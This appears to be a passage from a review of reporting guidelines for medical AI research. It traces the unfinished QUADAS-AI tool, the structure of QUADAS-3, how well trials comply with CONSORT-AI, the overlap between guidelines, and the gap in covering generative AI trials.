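*Revised Tool for the Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies Using AI* (Guni, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2024) is the protocol for turning the 2021 proposal into a finished tool. Liu is not among its six authors. The protocol mentions a steering committee of about 15 people but does not name them, so she may or may not have been a member.

By July 2024 the team had defined the tool's scope, reviewed the literature and completed the study of QUADAS-2. By the end of the year they planned to survey experts, consult patients, run a Delphi survey with perhaps 150 people and finalise the tool. This timetable was ambitious, given that the STARD-AI group had needed more than five years to get from its expert survey to publication.

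QUADAS-AI missed its deadline too. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses* (2026), a review of AI for fungal infections, notes that no consensus version was available when its search for studies closed, around the time QUADAS-3 came out in February 2026. In *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues (2026) still listed the tool as in development in July, but their search ended in February and their entry relies on the 2024 protocol, so the listing is weaker evidence than its date suggests. The QUADAS team's list at the University of Bristol, *Relevant publications*, includes QUADAS-3 but not QUADAS-AI. The tool was therefore still unpublished in early 2026, and its status since then is uncertain.

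QUADAS-3 changes what a finished QUADAS-AI should look like. In *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), reviewers begin by describing the ideal trial for their question, one that would measure the test's accuracy without bias in the right patients. For each study, they draw a diagram of how participants moved through it and choose which accuracy figures to assess. They then rate each figure separately, give reasons, and end with an overall judgment, which QUADAS-2 did not formally require. The domains are now participants, index test, target condition and analysis, with analysis replacing flow and timing.

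Rating each figure separately should suit AI research particularly well, because a paper often reports one sensitivity for scans from the developers' own hospital and another for scans from elsewhere. Reviewers using QUADAS-2 give the whole study one set of ratings, even if the second figure is much more trustworthy than the first. With QUADAS-3, they can rate the first figure at high risk of bias and the second at low risk.

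Guni and colleagues planned to use the structure of QUADAS-3 if a draft became available while they were working, or if they expected it to differ substantially from QUADAS-2. Otherwise they would keep to QUADAS-2. Penny Whiting of the University of Bristol leads QUADAS-3 and is one of the three people in the QUADAS-AI project team. *Piloting QUADAS-3* (2025), a paper on trials of the draft with users, was online by September 2025, before QUADAS-AI was finished. A draft was therefore almost certainly available in time, and the final QUADAS-AI tool should follow the new structure. Waiting for QUADAS-3 may also explain part of the delay.

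### Reviews that used QUADAS-AI early

Some reviewers have reported using QUADAS-AI before it was finished. Ju and colleagues state that they assessed their studies with it and call it "consensus-based", citing the 2021 letter and the 2024 protocol. But the letter is a proposal, and the protocol is a plan for reaching a consensus. At most, they can have developed their own questions from the letter's outline.

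They assessed the 34 studies that had enough data to combine. In the index test domain, only the seven that tested their system on outside data were rated low risk, so 27 (79%) had a problem. The figure in the reviews that used QUADAS-2 was 26%. The studies differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the stricter criterion.

Some of the criteria are also debatable. Ju and colleagues marked studies down on patient selection for using data that were not open to other researchers. Closed data make a result harder to check but do not distort it, and a hospital may have good reasons for keeping its patients' scans private. A risk-of-bias tool should assess whether a result is biased separately from whether others can check it.

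They also found that the five studies with a low risk of bias had a pooled sensitivity of 80%, against 89% for the other 29. The seven studies that used outside data had a pooled sensitivity of 78%, against 90% for the rest. If a low overall rating requires a low rating in every domain, all five low-risk studies must be among those seven, so the two comparisons are largely the same. They suggest that these systems do worse on unfamiliar data, but they provide little evidence about whether the rest of the assessment picks out studies with inflated results.

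Other reviewers were more cautious. Zhang, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Application of artificial intelligence in X-ray imaging analysis for knee arthroplasty*, considered QUADAS-AI but used QUADAS-2 because they found that QUADAS-AI was still a draft with immature questions. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a 2026 review, also used QUADAS-2. It warned that QUADAS-2 might miss biases specific to AI, such as leaks between training and test data, but did not examine those biases.

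*Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a 2026 review of AI that measures bone loss on dental X-rays, offers a better solution by keeping QUADAS-2 and adding five questions. The reviewers asked whether any patient appeared in both the training and test sets, whether the test data came from another centre or several centres, and whether the experts labelling the images were unaware of the AI system's answers. They also asked whether the researchers took images consecutively or at random instead of picking clear ones, and whether they justified the sample size. The reviewers fixed the scoring rules in advance and published their answers for every study, so a reader who disagrees with a question can see which ratings it affected.

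## How the guidelines fit together, and whether they improve research

TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI and the two trial guidelines each cover one kind of study, and a single product may need all of these studies before a hospital buys it. Ibrahim, Liu and Denniston (2021), in *Reporting guidelines for artificial intelligence in healthcare research*, advise researchers to pick the guideline for their study design first and then add guidance specific to AI. They argue that the quality of a study depends more on its design than on what it tests. For example, a trial that loses track of half its patients is weak whether it tested a drug or an algorithm.

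### One system, from development to purchase

Suppose a company develops an AI system that looks for diabetic damage in photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye. The table shows which document applies at each stage. It is based mainly on the list of guidelines in the TRIPOD+AI paper by Collins and colleagues.

| Stage | Question | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Building a model that estimates each patient's risk of losing sight | Do the predicted risks match what happens? | TRIPOD+AI |
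| Comparing the system's yes or no answers with specialists' diagnoses | How often is it right? | STARD-AI |
| Using it for the first time in a few clinics | Is it safe, and can staff work with it? | DECIDE-AI |
| Planning a randomised trial | What will the investigators do and measure? | SPIRIT-AI |
| Reporting the trial | Do patients do better? | CONSORT-AI |
| Comparing costs and benefits | Is it worth the money? | CHEERS-AI |
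| Reviewing the published studies | Can readers trust the results? | PROBAST+AI for predictions, QUADAS-AI (once finished) for diagnosis |

Each stage can expose a problem that the previous one could not. Suppose the system catches 90% of cases in the accuracy study, using pictures taken by specialist photographers. In the first clinics, nurses take the pictures, and many are too dark to read. The company fixes this and runs a trial. The system finds more disease, but just as many people lose their sight as without it, because many of those it flags never get an appointment with a specialist. Even after a successful trial, the hospital must still work out the cost. If the system wrongly flags 900 of every 10,000 people and each specialist appointment costs £100, false alarms cost £90,000 on top of the price of the software.

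DECIDE-AI covers small, early studies of AI systems in working clinics. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) wrote it, in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, because many systems did well on stored data but few had shown a real benefit to patients. These early studies let researchers check safety and see how people use a system before anyone pays for a large trial. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a review of such frameworks, 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups took part in the consensus process. The checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones.

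Liu is one of DECIDE-AI's 23 named authors. Most of the list is alphabetical, so her position doesn't indicate how much of the work she did. The project page of the IDEAL Collaboration, the research network behind the guideline, lists her among 11 external collaborators, separately from the larger expert group, so she was probably in the core team. Baptiste Vasey was the first author and the project's contact. The University of Birmingham again describes her part as "contributing".

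CHEERS-AI (2024) covers economic evaluations. Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* that fewer experts took part in the CHEERS-AI Delphi survey than in similar projects. In a pilot test, many economic evaluations lacked the AI-specific details that CHEERS-AI covers.

### What joins the documents, and what they miss

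Many of the same people wrote these documents. Liu and Alastair Denniston co-wrote SPIRIT-AI, CONSORT-AI, DECIDE-AI and TRIPOD+AI. Gary Collins led TRIPOD+AI, co-wrote DECIDE-AI and worked on STARD-AI. The overlap helps keep the terms and items consistent, and the TRIPOD+AI group drew on SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI for candidate items. But it also means agreement between the documents is weak evidence that they are right.

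The EQUATOR Network also links the guidelines. According to *Transparency, accountability, and scholarly integrity*, a 2026 review, EQUATOR lists every document in the table above except QUADAS-AI. Groups can also register guidelines they are still developing. Collins and colleagues registered TRIPOD+AI in May 2019, almost five years before they published it, so other groups could see the work was under way.

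The guidelines still overlap somewhat. The retinal system's accuracy study falls under both STARD-AI and CLAIM, the checklist for AI in medical imaging, so reporting it would mean answering many of the same questions twice.

The clearest gap is in monitoring AI systems after they are bought and put into everyday use, when a new camera or a change in the patients could make them less accurate. None of the guidelines listed by Collins and colleagues is specifically for this. López Medina and colleagues found a similar imbalance among 46 frameworks for evaluating clinical AI. They put 88% in the research-use category, and only about a quarter of the 46 addressed human oversight. In 2022, Liu and five colleagues published the medical algorithmic audit, a tool for assessing the safety of AI medical devices, but it is not a reporting guideline.

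### STANDING Together and the data behind the fairness items

Under TRIPOD+AI, authors report how well a model performs in key groups of patients. They cannot do this if nobody recorded which group each patient belonged to. STANDING Together, a project that Liu led, addresses this problem in the datasets themselves.

Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, set out the project's 29 recommendations in two parts. Under the first, people who compile health datasets should describe the data's contents and shortcomings. Under the second, people who use the data to develop or test AI should find out how those shortcomings affect different groups. For example, the compilers of a public collection of retinal photographs might disclose that they had not recorded ethnicity. A company using the photographs to develop or test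 AI would then know that it needed other data to compare ethnic groups.

Alderman and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose developers used past spending on health care as a measure of patients' need for it. Less money had gone to Black patients than they needed, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. More data of the same kind would have repeated the error, so the developers had to change what the algorithm predicted.

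The project held three rounds of a Delphi survey. The first had 194 participants from 25 countries, the second had 106, and the third, on a single late item, had 71. Twenty-six people then met to make the final decisions, and dropped three of the 32 items they considered. In all, more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, including through interviews and a public consultation.

Liu was one of six people who convened the working group, and she is the paper's last and corresponding author. Alderman and colleagues want the recommendations to prompt questions rather than serve as a checklist. That is sensible for a problem with so many causes, but it will be harder to measure whether anyone follows them.

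### How fully trials follow CONSORT-AI

The best evidence on whether researchers follow the guidelines concerns CONSORT-AI. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI*, scored 65 trials published in the two years after the guideline came out. Liu was the senior author and one of the two people who scored the AI items. The median trial met 90% of the full checklist and 86% of the 14 AI items. Only ten trials cited CONSORT-AI, and 41 cited no reporting guideline.

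Most of the trials had serious omissions despite those high averages. Only 20% met the item on the algorithm's version, and only 31% met the item on access to the full protocol.

Two later reviews found lower scores. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* (Zhong, Zhu and Huang, 2025) found that 19 trials reported 65% of the AI items and 21 protocols reported 68% of those in SPIRIT-AI. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) scored 74 reports of generative AI trials, nearly all of which tested large language models. Nine of the reports cited CONSORT-AI.

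| Share of trial reports meeting the item | Martindale and colleagues (65) | Zhong and colleagues (19) | Ko and colleagues (74) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the algorithm | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Handling of poor or missing input data | 63% | 11% | 0% |
| Analysis of errors | 77% | 11% | 36% |
| Access to the system or its code | 42% | 16% | 42% |

Differences in scoring probably explain much of this large gap. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it did not apply to the trial. Ko and colleagues left such items out, divided the others into questions and counted an item as reported only if the paper answered all of its questions. The item on poor input data had eight questions, which makes the zero less surprising. But even when Ko and colleagues gave credit for each question answered, the average was only 5%.

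The wording of the checklist may be partly to blame. Even with help from people who wrote CONSORT-AI, Martindale and colleagues had trouble telling apart the item about poor input data and the item about what data are eligible for the trial. Researchers filling in the checklist for the first time could easily confuse the two.

### Why these scores cannot show that the guideline worked

Martindale and colleagues scored no trials from before CONSORT-AI, so they could not measure whether reporting improved. Later trials in their two-year period scored no better than earlier ones, but two years is short, and some authors may have written their papers before they knew of the guideline.

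Trials that cited CONSORT-AI met a median of 96% of the full checklist, against 84% for those that cited no guideline. But this may be because careful authors are more likely both to use a checklist and to report fully without one. In support of this explanation, the review also found that trials in journals that required the ordinary CONSORT 2010 checklist met a median of 86% of the AI items, against 79% in journals that required no guideline. CONSORT 2010 does not contain the AI items, so it is unlikely to have caused the difference. Those journals probably attract more careful authors or edit more strictly.

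Ko and colleagues similarly found that reports that cited CONSORT-AI met 64% of the applicable AI items, compared with 47% for reports that did not. However, the reports that cited it were not detectably better at stating the version of the AI system or analysing errors.

A journal could settle whether CONSORT-AI improves papers by randomly choosing half of the AI trial reports it receives, checking them against the guideline before publication, and comparing the final papers with the other half. In *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials*, Moher, Boutron and colleagues cite a 2011 randomised trial of using reporting guidelines during peer review as evidence that guidelines improve papers. That trial is better evidence than any of the AI reviews offer, but it did not test CONSORT-AI.

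### Who requires the guidelines

The 65 trials in Martindale and colleagues' review appeared in 52 journals. In May 2023, 28 of these journals required CONSORT 2010, but only two, *The Lancet Digital Health* and *The Lancet Gastroenterology*, required CONSORT-AI. *Ophthalmology Science* recommended it. The CONSORT-AI group had contacted the editors of more than 110 journals, so lack of publicity does not fully explain why so few required it.

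BMJ Future Health describes SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI as "adopted by major medical journals and regulators", which somewhat overstates what regulators have done. Martindale and colleagues report that the World Health Organization and the US and UK medical device regulators have referred to CONSORT-AI, but not that any of them requires it. Liu also helped define evidence standards for digital health products for NICE, which advises the NHS on what to use, and is on the board of the UK regulator's AI Airlock, a scheme for testing how to regulate AI medical devices.

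A journal's requirement may have little effect unless someone checks that authors comply. Moher and colleagues, who lead SPIRIT and CONSORT, complain that some journals merely "encourage" the use of guidelines and that it is unclear how journals monitor compliance. They also say that universities do not require their staff to use guidelines and that funders do not appear to either. Martindale and colleagues suggest having authors select the type of study when they submit a paper, so that the journal's software can send them the right checklist.

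### Are there too many guidelines?

In *Reporting guidelines in medical artificial intelligence* (2024), Kolbinger, Veldhuizen and colleagues found 26 guidelines for medical AI, 21 of them published since 2020. Only nine came from a well-documented consensus process, and 11 had no clear formal process. The 26 guidelines contained just 37 distinct items, so they overlapped heavily. Kolbinger and colleagues argue that researchers do not know which guideline to follow or whether journals will enforce it. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, a 2026 review, assessed 16 guidance documents for radiology alone.

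The guidelines also vary widely in quality. Vinay and colleagues scored 27 documents with AGREE II, a tool for appraising clinical guidelines. For rigour of development, STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI scored 99%, CONSORT-AI 97%, CLAIM 29% and MINIMAR, another general AI checklist, 18%. These scores should be read with some caution, because AGREE II suits advice on treating patients better than advice on writing papers. For example, Vinay and colleagues faulted TRIPOD+AI for not clearly presenting the options for managing a health condition, which it isn't meant to do. A checklist may also score highly because it was developed carefully, yet have little effect.

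The usual reply is that different studies need different items. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a 2026 review, makes this point about DECIDE-AI, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI. It is a good defence of the documents in the retinal example, because an accuracy study has no treatment costs to report and an economic evaluation may have no new images. It is a much weaker defence of the 12 single-specialty guidelines in Kolbinger and colleagues' review, because dermatologists and radiologists both need to explain where their images came from and whether the same patients appeared in both the training and test data.

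### What the 2025 updates changed

Moher and colleagues also think there are too many guidelines. They cite a count of 262 across health research and plan to reduce the number of extensions to SPIRIT and CONSORT. Anyone who wants to create a new one must now explain why it is needed.

They took a first step in 2025, when they updated both checklists. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* has 30 items, including a section on open science. The updates absorbed material from several extensions, such as those on harms and outcomes, but not from the AI extensions. Instead, the *CONSORT 2025 editable checklist* (Hopewell, 2025) recommends that authors also read any relevant extension.

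CONSORT-AI therefore still follows the 2010 checklist, and its item numbers no longer match those in CONSORT 2025. For example, item 25 in CONSORT-AI covers access to the system or its code, but item 25 in CONSORT 2025 is a table of the patients' characteristics at the start of the trial. Authors can match the items by topic, but this adds needless work to using a guideline that few of them cite. Moher and colleagues planned to contact the developers of extensions about updating them, but Ko and colleagues were still using the 2020 version of CONSORT-AI in October 2026.

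### The gap for generative AI

Generative AI is a larger problem. TRIPOD+AI is for models that estimate a risk or another outcome, not for language models that write free text. CONSORT-AI covers AI in general, but its items suit a system that receives a scan and returns a result. A chatbot's input is whatever the user types, and its answer also depends on the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a setting that controls randomness.

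These details can change the result of a trial. Ko and colleagues cite a simulation in which researchers repeatedly gave four emergency cases to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. At the least random setting, its leading diagnosis was always right when it had the physical examination findings. At a more random setting, it was right 89.4% of the time, and the average number of different diagnoses it produced rose from 4.5 to about 26. CONSORT-AI does not cover the randomness setting or the system prompt, and only 20 of the 74 reports gave the prompt. The model version can also be unclear, since "GPT-4" has been the name of several models.

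Newer guidelines cover some of this. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) is for studies that develop, adapt or evaluate large language models. Authors who follow it report the model's name, version and last training date, and how they wrote the prompts and adjusted the model. MI-CLAIM-GEN (2025) also covers the other parts of a system, such as software that looks up documents for the model, and steps to protect privacy. CHART (2025) is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. None of the three was written specifically for randomised trials.

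The need is greatest in trials where patients or the public use the AI themselves. All 23 reports of trials with clinicians as users fully explained how the system's output affected decisions or care, but only six of the 38 with lay users did. A lay user is less likely than a doctor to notice a wrong answer, so readers need to know what guidance the participants received. Liu's Birmingham profile lists related work with PATH, a global health organisation, on real-world trials of language models that assist community health workers in places with few resources.

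Ko and colleagues want a new extension of CONSORT-AI for generative AI. Martindale and colleagues had already suggested language models as a focus for future versions of CONSORT-AI itself. Revising the existing guideline seems better, because it could also fix the numbering and would not add to the list of guidelines that Moher and colleagues are trying to shorten.
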